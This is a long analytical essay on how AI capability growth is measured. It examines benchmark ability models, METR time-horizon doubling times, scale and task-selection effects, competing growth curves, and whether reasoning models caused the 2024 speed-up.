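C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which is high when a benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty. (This α is unrelated to the one in the quantization model.) A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4o has an estimated ability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65, so on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4o would score 28% and GPT-5 would score 93%.

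Ho and colleagues fitted this model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. It explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The fit used no information about dates, yet the estimated ability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year.

This fit is weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems. Suppose each skill followed its own S-curve over time, with midpoint t_b and width w_b, and all models released on the same day were equally good. Scores would then equal σ((t − t_b)/w_b). This is the one-ability model's equation, with the release date as ability, the midpoint as difficulty and 1/w_b as the slope, so that model would fit perfectly even if the S-curves were entirely separate.

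Models released at about the same time are more informative, because differences between them can't be due to release date. If there were only one ability, a model weaker than its contemporaries in one subject would be weaker in every subject. The data include small and large models from the same families, and the fairly good fit across them gives some support to the idea of a single ability.

There are clear exceptions, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho et al. cite their colleague Burnham, who found that two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was close to general ability. The second, which he named "Claudiness",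 combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, as Claude models typically do.

This unevenness has persisted. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has an overall ECI of 166 but scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall (164) but higher on software engineering (167). If these scores share a scale with the main index, Astra's six-point gap equals slightly more than one doubling of the 80% time horizon, using Naam's conversion of five points per doubling. This difference between skills is real but small compared with the progress in both since GPT-4.

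### Crashing waves and rising tides

Benchmarks in mathematics and programming may be a poor guide to how AI improves at ordinary work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the MIT FutureTech research group, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden surges in performance across thousands of workplace tasks. They call it a "crashing wave" when AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, and a "rising tide" when performance improves gradually on many tasks at once.

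The study started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. The final set contained 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five of the 41 AI models tested answered each example, and people with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9. An answer succeeded if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without edits. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers met this standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's.

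If progress came in crashing waves, success rates should fall steeply as tasks get longer. Each new model would then suddenly master tasks just beyond the previous one's limit. Mertens and colleagues found a shallow decline instead. When tasks were ten times as long, the log-odds of success were 0.27 lower, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. When they analysed METR's data in the same way, the drop was 1.08, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%.

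Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and the gains were broadly similar across most occupational groups. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. Larger models also beat smaller ones from the same period, but mostly on short tasks.

In the study, the length of task that AI could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, at the fast end of existing estimates, including METR's. This figure is easy to misread because the curve is so flat that one doubling of task length corresponds to only about two percentage points of success. Mertens and colleagues say this is why they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

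The researchers also considered whether the curve is flat only because workers misjudged how long tasks take. To explain the whole difference from METR, the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. They think a more likely reason is that open-ended office work differs from programming tasks with definite answers. The format may matter too. The models received all the information they needed in the prompt and wrote a single answer of at most 700 words, without opening files or using other software. Tasks that take a person days because of those steps may have been much easier for the models.

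The results are good evidence against large surges across whole occupations, at least up to late 2025. They are less informative about individual tasks, because only five models tried each example. If AI suddenly mastered one small task after another, the average would still rise gradually, as it does in the quantization model.

### Time horizons in different domains

Comparing time horizons avoids some of the problems with benchmark scores, because horizons have no fixed ceiling. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and human completion times that were often estimates. For self-driving, METR used a different method, based on data from Tesla.

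In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involve using a computer's screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling these skills were about two years behind. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

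These skills were therefore at very different levels, and some were improving much faster than others, as the component-curve view claims. The view also claims that individual skills flatten at different times, but the comparison did not show this.

The method might have missed a slowdown, though. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models did almost as well on questions that take people longer as on quick ones. This makes a time horizon hard to calculate near the top of a benchmark, where a slowdown might appear. METR also warns that people may design benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would leave stagnant skills out of the comparison. An S-curve also looks exponential while it is still far below its ceiling.

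Time horizons don't suit some skills. On Video-MME, which tests understanding of videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about clips under two minutes long and 67% of questions about clips of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but METR does not treat that number as a measure of ability because a video's length is only weakly related to how hard the questions are.

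### The problem with the vertical axis

Any claim about the shape of progress assumes that equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of improvement. In temperature, for example, going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C. Nobody has shown that any measure of AI capability has this property, and without it, an apparent acceleration may reflect the scale more than the AI.

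Ho and colleagues' own results illustrate the problem. They found that ability scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well through the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

A steady gain of 0.55 ability units a year therefore multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year, so the same models improve at a constant pace in ability units but exponentially in hours. The horizon rose from 4 hours 53 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, in METR's revised figures, to just under 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that rise was larger than all previous AI progress combined, though few people would describe one model update that way.

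It is hard to say which scale is right. In the one-ability model, the distances between AI models depend on the choice of a logistic curve. With that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as going from 73% to 88%. With the cut-off straight line, which fitted about as well, the first gain is about 1.5 times the second.

Time horizons are measured in real units, but human working time may not be proportional to difficulty. Someone who can solve one problem in an hour may need weeks for another that is only moderately harder. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, steady improvement in AI will appear as an exponential rise in the horizon.

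The choice of tests can also distort the scale. People tend to write new benchmarks that current models can almost do. If recent ones focus on multi-step reasoning and separate models more finely, steady progress could look like a speed-up. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they ran the same method on simulated data with no acceleration, they still found an acceleration 38% of the time. METR's data also suggest faster growth in 2024, but this isn't fully independent confirmation if METR's longer tasks also separate models more finely than its short ones.

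The objection has a limit, however. Suppose g converts one capability scale into another and is smooth and always increasing. If ability at time t is C(t), the rate of progress on the new scale is

g′(C) × C′(t)

When the rate of progress changes abruptly, C is the same just before and just after the change. So g′(C) is the same too, and it cancels out when one rate is divided by the other. If progress suddenly doubles in speed on one scale, it therefore doubles on every smooth rescaling. Gradual acceleration, however, can become steady growth or even a slowdown on a different scale.

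In practice, this helps only a little. Estimating a rate takes many months of model releases, during which C and g′(C) both change. A scale built from several tests may also have sudden bends of its own.

S-curves are just as sensitive to the choice of scale. A logistic curve becomes a straight line when plotted as log-odds, so its inflection point disappears. But a skill that stops improving is flat on every scale. Skills that have stalled while others advance would therefore be much stronger evidence for separate curves than more S-shaped benchmark histories.

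## Is the growth of task time horizons a smooth exponential?

METR's case for an exponential starts with how well a straight line fits the logged time horizons of frontier models. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to models released between 2019 and 2025 and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The R², which is the share of the variation in the logged horizons that the line accounts for, was at least 0.96 in every version of the data and method they used.

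A high R² is easier to get here than it sounds, because the horizon doubled more than eleven times over the period and any deviations from the line are small next to that growth. Even the hypothetical staircase described earlier, with its long flat stretches, would give an R² of about 0.97 over the same number of doublings. METR's fit is good evidence that the horizon has grown roughly exponentially over the long run, but much weaker evidence about what happened from one year to the next.

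Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line in ordinary minutes and a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a definite date, and both fitted poorly. They considered a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows:

log h = a + b·e^(c(t + d))

When c is small, this curve is almost identical to an ordinary exponential, as is the early part of a logistic curve. They had only 12 frontier models, and a two-parameter line already fitted very well, so they thought extra parameters would be more likely to fit noise than to improve forecasts.

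That is a sensible way to choose a forecast, but it doesn't show that the growth rate is constant. The paper included some evidence that it may not be, since o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

### Three doubling times

When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it reported a different doubling time for each starting date. The yearly growth factors below are calculated from the new figures.

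| Models released | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year | Doubling time, old suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 196 days (162 to 223) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times | 165 days (129 to 211) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 109 days |

A true exponential has the same doubling time whatever the starting date. On the old suite, a constant rate was plausible because the intervals for the first two periods overlapped widely. On the new suite, the interval for models since 2023 ends at 161 days, just below the old suite's range for the whole period. (The new suite has no long-run interval of its own because METR carried over the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.) The intervals also leave out error from the small number of models. Only 11 of those tested on the new suite were at the frontier.

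The 89-day figure is the least secure of the three. On the new suite, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 fourteen months earlier. A trend line that starts in 2024 is therefore steeper because it begins at the end of a slow period. Similarly, in METR's early work for the original paper, models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, which Kwa and colleagues judged not robust enough to extrapolate.

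Later models offer a better test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025. At the original paper's rate of one doubling every 207 days, the frontier should have reached a little over three hours by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 appeared. METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval starting at about five. METR also calculated several adjusted estimates after removing publicly available tasks and correcting for errors in task lengths, and even the lowest was 5 hours 9 minutes. A 131-day doubling time would have given about six hours and an 89-day one about 15, both within the interval. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was near the top of its own range, the old rate could barely fit these estimates, but the simplest reading is that growth had sped up. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion on three of its four capability metrics.

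A single exponential can describe the whole period on average, but it's a poor guide to the last two or three years. Forecasters often give a range for the doubling time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts it at four to seven months. Over two years, that range implies anywhere from 11-fold to 64-fold growth.

Errors in the growth rate affect long forecasts far more than errors in the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and calculate that, with a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would slip by 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long, but by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

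### Why steady inputs could give a steady trend

Time horizons could grow exponentially because something that drives them does too, and computing power is the obvious candidate. According to Kwa and colleagues, the computation used to train the leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025. That is about 13 doublings, compared with eleven or twelve for the horizon. If computation alone drove the horizon, each doubling of computation would have brought a little less than one doubling of the horizon. But spending, data and the number of researchers also rose over those years, so the match doesn't show that computation was the cause.

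Many small improvements would also produce a steady trend. Suppose developers find one improvement a month, in the data, the training method or the surrounding software, and each lengthens the horizon by 10%. Seven of them multiply it by 1.95, so the horizon doubles about every seven months. If one improvement failed or arrived late, the effect would not be noticeable on METR's chart.

Then there is the way that small gains in accuracy add up over a long task, which Sinha and colleagues emphasised in 2025. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is pⁿ, and the length at which it falls to one half is

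n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. If each step takes a person one minute, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the time horizon from just over an hour to eleven and a half hours, but progress would seem to have nearly stopped on a test of single steps.

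This explains why the horizon can grow so fast, but not why it should grow at a constant rate. That would require the error rate to halve at regular intervals, which might happen if errors fall as a power of computation while computation grows exponentially. But this is an assumption about the inputs and doesn't follow from the arithmetic of long tasks.

The assumption that every step carries the same risk of fatal error is also too simple. It implies that a model's 80% horizon should be about three times shorter than its 50% horizon. The measured gap was four to six times, so success falls off more gradually than the formula predicts. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and models can recover from mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects half of them does about as well as one that makes half as many errors and corrects none. Recovery seems to have improved.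 When Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts, 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures came from repeating an action that hadn't worked, compared with 2 of o1's 32.

The inputs may no longer be steady. METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the results. The company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on its benchmark index since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was sure that faster growth in computation was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though with great uncertainty.

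If that is right, growth has sped up at one leading company, for a reason that could speed it up further. But the index isn't a time horizon, and it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also said that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Outsiders can't judge this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

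### How much depends on the tasks?

METR has more confidence in the slope of its trend than in any single point on it. All the models attempt the same tasks, so a suite that happens to be easy for AI raises every horizon together, which moves the line up on a log chart without changing its slope. An error in GPT-2's horizon alone does change the slope. Using only GPT-2 and o3, the doubling time is about 5.4 months if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and 6.7 months if it was three seconds. METR says in a note on the limits of its measurements that it hardly matters which value is right. That slightly understates the difference, though either value fits the general picture of rapid exponential growth.

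The argument fails if the errors vary with task length, because mistakes about long tasks affect only the newest models. Long tasks also have the least data. In 2025 the time horizon of frontier models rose from about one hour to several, but one critic counted only 14 tasks in the original suite between one and four hours long. People have completed very few of the longest tasks under timed conditions. According to METR's note, Tom Cunningham, who also works there, raised the concern that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of those tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

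The errors in task lengths are probably large. METR's analysis found that 80% of its estimated lengths fall within a factor of four of the true value. Even when someone has completed the task, 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three. The tasks rated longest probably rank there partly because someone overestimated them, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to measure this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to a suite without noise. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while horizons before Claude Opus 4.5 changed little. The method is rough (adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the result), but this kind of bias would make progress appear to accelerate.

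The January change of suite shows how much a reasonable choice of tasks can affect the measured trend. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. The horizon therefore grew 54-fold between those two models on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one, which shortens the implied doubling time from 172 days to 151.

The correction METR made in March was minor by comparison. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every model's success rate appear to fall more gently with task length than it did. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so it exaggerated growth. The largest cut to any model's horizon was 20%, which is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the rate since 2023.

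Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and this raises their estimated 50% horizons because the logistic curve can fit the failures only by becoming shallower. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few long tasks can affect the estimate just as much. Excluding the public tasks lowered the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

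It is also unclear whether time horizons grow at the same rate on other kinds of work. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks, but between January 2023 and May 2025 their success rate on tasks under an hour rose by the same 40 percentage points in the messier and the tidier half. However, none of the tasks scored above 8, and writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Naam reports that on real work inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Horizons could therefore grow exponentially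 on checkable tasks but more slowly on others.

### Does the fitting method create the trend?

Some critics think the exponential trend is partly built into METR's method. If a suite had 160 tasks spread evenly over 16 doublings of length, from one second to about 18 hours, each doubling would contain ten tasks. A model that solved every task up to its horizon and none beyond would double its horizon with every ten more tasks it solved. Its average score would then determine its horizon, and a steady rise in scores would produce an exponential rise in horizons. METR's tasks are spread over a similar range, and one critic found that the models' average scores and the distribution of task lengths were enough to reproduce the trend.

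This is a fair description of what the method does to scores, but it doesn't explain the timing. The method doesn't make developers' models solve ten more tasks every seven months. If they had solved ten more in one year and only five more in the next, the doubling time would have lengthened from 12 months to 24, and the line on the chart would have bent. Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, note that the calculation of a model's horizon doesn't use its release date. The exponential growth over time is an empirical result, and they don't dispute it in their paper.

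The logistic curve isn't responsible either. METR tried eleven alternatives, including a rolling average of success rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice, reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time a task takes humans, as in the model of fatal errors above. On a set of mathematical programming problems, the two curves ranked AI models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size.

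What survives of the criticism concerns the logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling of human time as an equal increase in difficulty. To test that assumption, Fithian and Nguyen replaced METR's formula with

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, α is the AI model's ability, and β is a slope shared by all models. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method takes it to be a straight line, while Fithian and Nguyen let the data choose any smooth curve that never falls. In a fuller version, each task also has a hidden difficulty of its own, and related tasks can be unusually hard or easy as a group. They fitted each version to part of the data and tested its predictions on the rest. Merely giving all models the same slope beat METR's method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, and the flexible curve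 improved the predictions further.

The flat stretch they found, between about 2 and 30 minutes, makes growth hard to interpret. In the equation, a small rise in ability, Δα, raises log₂ h by approximately Δα/(β·f′), where f′ is the slope of f at the model's horizon. Where f is nearly flat, f′ is close to zero, so a small improvement in ability can produce a large jump in the horizon. Steady progress in ability would therefore appear as a burst of growth in 2023 and 2024, when frontier models crossed that range, and then a return to slower growth.

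### Curves that fit the past and disagree about the future

Even if the scale and the measurements were settled, several kinds of growth would be hard to tell apart. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the January data with a Bayesian model that jointly estimates each task's difficulty, each AI model's ability and the trend in ability. It compares four shapes for that trend. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially. The other three shapes allow growth to speed up or level off.

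The four models fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting data left out of the fit differ by at most about six points, which is too little to show which model is best. Their forecasts differ much more. The table gives the average predicted date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with the 95% credible interval (the range that contains the date with 95% probability if the model is right).

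| Trend in ability | Growth of the horizon | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | Slower or faster, depending on the fit | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
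| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight-line fit, which assumes exponential growth, has the horizon doubling every 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The power law allows growth to be faster or slower than exponential, and the data favoured faster. But the saturating curve, which forecasts that growth will slow, fits equally well, so a long-range forecast depends mostly on the choice of formula. The intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human task times as exactly known.

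In reply, a METR researcher pointed out that the horizon data go back to GPT-2, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full history best. Adding the older models brought the four scores even closer together, to within about three points, but also revealed a kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, that no single smooth curve fits well. The reanalysis could not distinguish among the four smooth curves, and it did not test a line with a change of slope, so an uneven curve might still fit better than all of them.

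According to the same analysis, METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. METR's researchers disputed this, and a statistician who works with the organisation said his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The disagreement matters to anyone deciding which jobs to give an AI system, but it has little bearing on the shape of the trend, since it moves the forecast dates by about a year at most.

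Hyperbolic growth is the most extreme possibility. The horizon would follow

h = A/(t₁ − t)^q

and become infinite at the date t₁. This is less absurd than it sounds. As Kwa and colleagues point out, an AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon by definition, so growth would have to outpace any exponential before such a system appeared.

In 2025 one forecaster reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's data better than an exponential did. He had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared the errors in ordinary time units. Fitting to logarithms gives less weight to errors on the longest horizons, so the exponential was bound to look worse. When both curves were fitted the same way, the exponential fitted better whether the errors were measured in time units or in logarithms, and the forecaster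 accepted the correction. The Bayesian reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the one assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it.

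## Did time horizons jump when reasoning models appeared?

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. At first sight, METR's data show a jump in time horizons around that date. Horizons had grown slowly for more than a year and then rose steeply.

### A slow year and a fast one

The table lists eight models from this period. Most of the time horizons come from the January release by METR (2026), but four of the older ones come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's original data. The last column gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition.

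| Model | Released | Horizon, old suite | Horizon, new suite | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 126.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 minutes | not given | 126.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | about 5 minutes | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 minutes | not given | 130.0 |
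| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | not given | 135.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 141.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 147.1 |

At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have quadrupled in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Instead, it rose by a factor of 1.7 on the old suite and about 1.4 on the new one. In the next eleven months, up to o3, it rose tenfold on the old suite and about 24-fold on the new one.

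Part of this contrast depends on where the comparison starts, because GPT-4 was itself a large advance. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of 36 seconds in March 2022, so the horizon grew ninefold in the year before the slow period. From GPT-4 to o3, the horizon on the old suite doubled every six months on average, which is close to the long-run rate. On those figures, the burst of 2024 and early 2025 mostly made up for the slow year before it. But on the new suite the horizon doubled every five months over the same period, and the models that followed o3 kept up a fast pace, so catching up can't fully explain the burst.

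Measured time horizons also depend on the software used to run the tasks. When METR ran the old tasks in a new software environment, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes. This lower value makes progress look slower during the slow year and faster after it.

The pattern in METR's published figures probably didn't come from the flat stretch in task difficulty that Fithian and Nguyen found, where a small gain in ability can look like a large one. Fithian and Nguyen also estimated each AI's ability from its results on tasks of every length. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line method, and matched them more closely than the horizons from their improved model did. The straight-line method seems to average over the flat stretch, so its results behave more like a general ability score than like true task lengths. The slow year and the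 fast rise therefore appear in ability as well.

The best ECI score shows the same pattern. It rose by only 2.6 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then by almost 14 in the seven months to o1, which scored 142.7 in December 2024. Individual scores are uncertain by several points (GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130), but the difference between the two periods is large.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

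The most careful test of whether progress sped up is the April 2026 study by Epoch AI. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the new suite
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several benchmarks that range from competition problems to FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

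Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the measure and t is years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | y = a₁ + b₁t for non-reasoning models, y = a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models | Allows a step and a slope change |
| Piecewise line | A straight line with at most one break | Allows a change of rate at any date |
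| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Accelerates slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Accelerates steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Accelerates at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Accelerates exponentially |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because the horizon is on a log scale, the straight line means that the horizon, measured in minutes, grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that it grows as a double exponential.

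A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Its method, expanding-window validation, fits each curve to the earliest four or five observations, measures the error on later models, then adds the next observation and repeats. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each window.

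The researchers also prepared the data in four ways. One version interpolated day by day between record-setting models, because a burst of frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. To check the rankings, they removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

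The reasoning split predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started above the non-reasoning line (a step), and their own line was two to three times as steep (a slope change). Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the study is much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up in a single jump.

Epoch AI also chose the reasoning split with hindsight, already knowing that reasoning models had done well. The split uses each model's type as well as its date, while the other seven curves use only dates. Windows that closed before September 2024 contained no reasoning models, so they could not test the split's second line. The split's good results must therefore come mainly from the later windows, which cover less than two years.

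WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests the format is the reason. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused recent training on working under such limits. If that is right, the speed-up came from training on particular kinds of work and didn't carry over fully even to another programming test. But there was only about a year of WeirdML data before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

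The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The three results are also not fully independent, because the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks and, as discussed earlier, the choice of tests can distort several scales in the same way.

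### How large was the step?

In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the trend line for reasoning models that set a record rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the two lines were 4.7 points apart. That step equals about nine months of progress at the old rate or, using Naam's conversion, roughly one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

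By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the old line would have reached about 144 if it had continued. The initial jump in 2024 accounts for about a quarter of that 18-point gap, and faster growth since then accounts for the rest.

The two lines may exaggerate the difference between the kinds of model, though. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but scores didn't rise steadily over that period. They rose by 2.6 points in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, or about 2 points a year, and then by 8.8 points in the nine and a half months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, or about 11 a year. The second rate doesn't depend on GPT-4.5 alone, since it is almost the same if the line stops at Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024. Progress in non-reasoning models had therefore sped up too, to nearly the rate that reasoning models would sustain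 over the following two years.

This suggests instead that progress sped up for both kinds of model around the middle of 2024, and that reasoning models had an additional lead. In December, o1 was 7.5 points ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI classes as a reasoning model, was about 4 points ahead of GPT-4.5. Those gaps are a plausible size for the step, but much of the slope change may have had another cause. The comparison can't continue past GPT-4.5, because Epoch AI classes every later model as a reasoning model.

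### Did the speed-up begin too early?

If reasoning models caused the change, the trend should bend in September 2024 or later, but several estimates place the bend before then. A previous analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 8-point rate depends partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI considers highly uncertain.

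One forecaster fitted METR's horizons with two line segments and repeated the fit thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. The median date of the bend was late April 2024, and half the estimates fell between late February and early May. Almost none were later than GPT-4o's release in mid-May, probably because GPT-4o is the last model of the slow period and the next one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was already well above it.

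These dates are less precise than they look. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after the forecaster's median date and just after the release of o1-preview. A few of the forecaster's fits put the bend as early as the start of 2023.

Fits of this kind may also date the change too early. Usually the two segments have to meet, so they can represent a bend but not a step. Epoch AI's lines for the two kinds of model don't have to meet, and they are 4.7 points apart in September 2024. The gap narrows by nearly 8 points for each year further back, so the lines cross in early February 2024. An analyst who forced such lines to meet could therefore find a bend several months before the first reasoning model, even if nothing had changed until that model appeared.

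Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a more serious problem for the idea that the jump began with reasoning models, because the evidence doesn't depend on how anyone fits a trend line. Anthropic released this non-reasoning model in June 2024, five weeks after GPT-4o, and its horizon on METR's original suite was twice as long as GPT-4o's. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came three months later. Its horizon was only 18% longer than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the longest horizon of any non-reasoning model at the time.

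On the ECI, the large gain came instead with o1-preview, which scored almost 6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 1.2 points above GPT-4o on that index, so it may have been unusually good at the kind of tasks in METR's suite. Either way, progress sped up during 2024 on both measures, but the speedup began with a different model on each. This difference fits poorly with a theory in which one new kind of model produces one jump.

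### What could have caused it?

Epoch AI does not credit reasoning alone. Within a few months, developers began using much more computation at answer time, relying more heavily on reinforcement learning and training models to write out their reasoning. The two lines in Epoch AI's study separate models by whether they were trained to write out their reasoning, but these groups usually differ in the other ways too.

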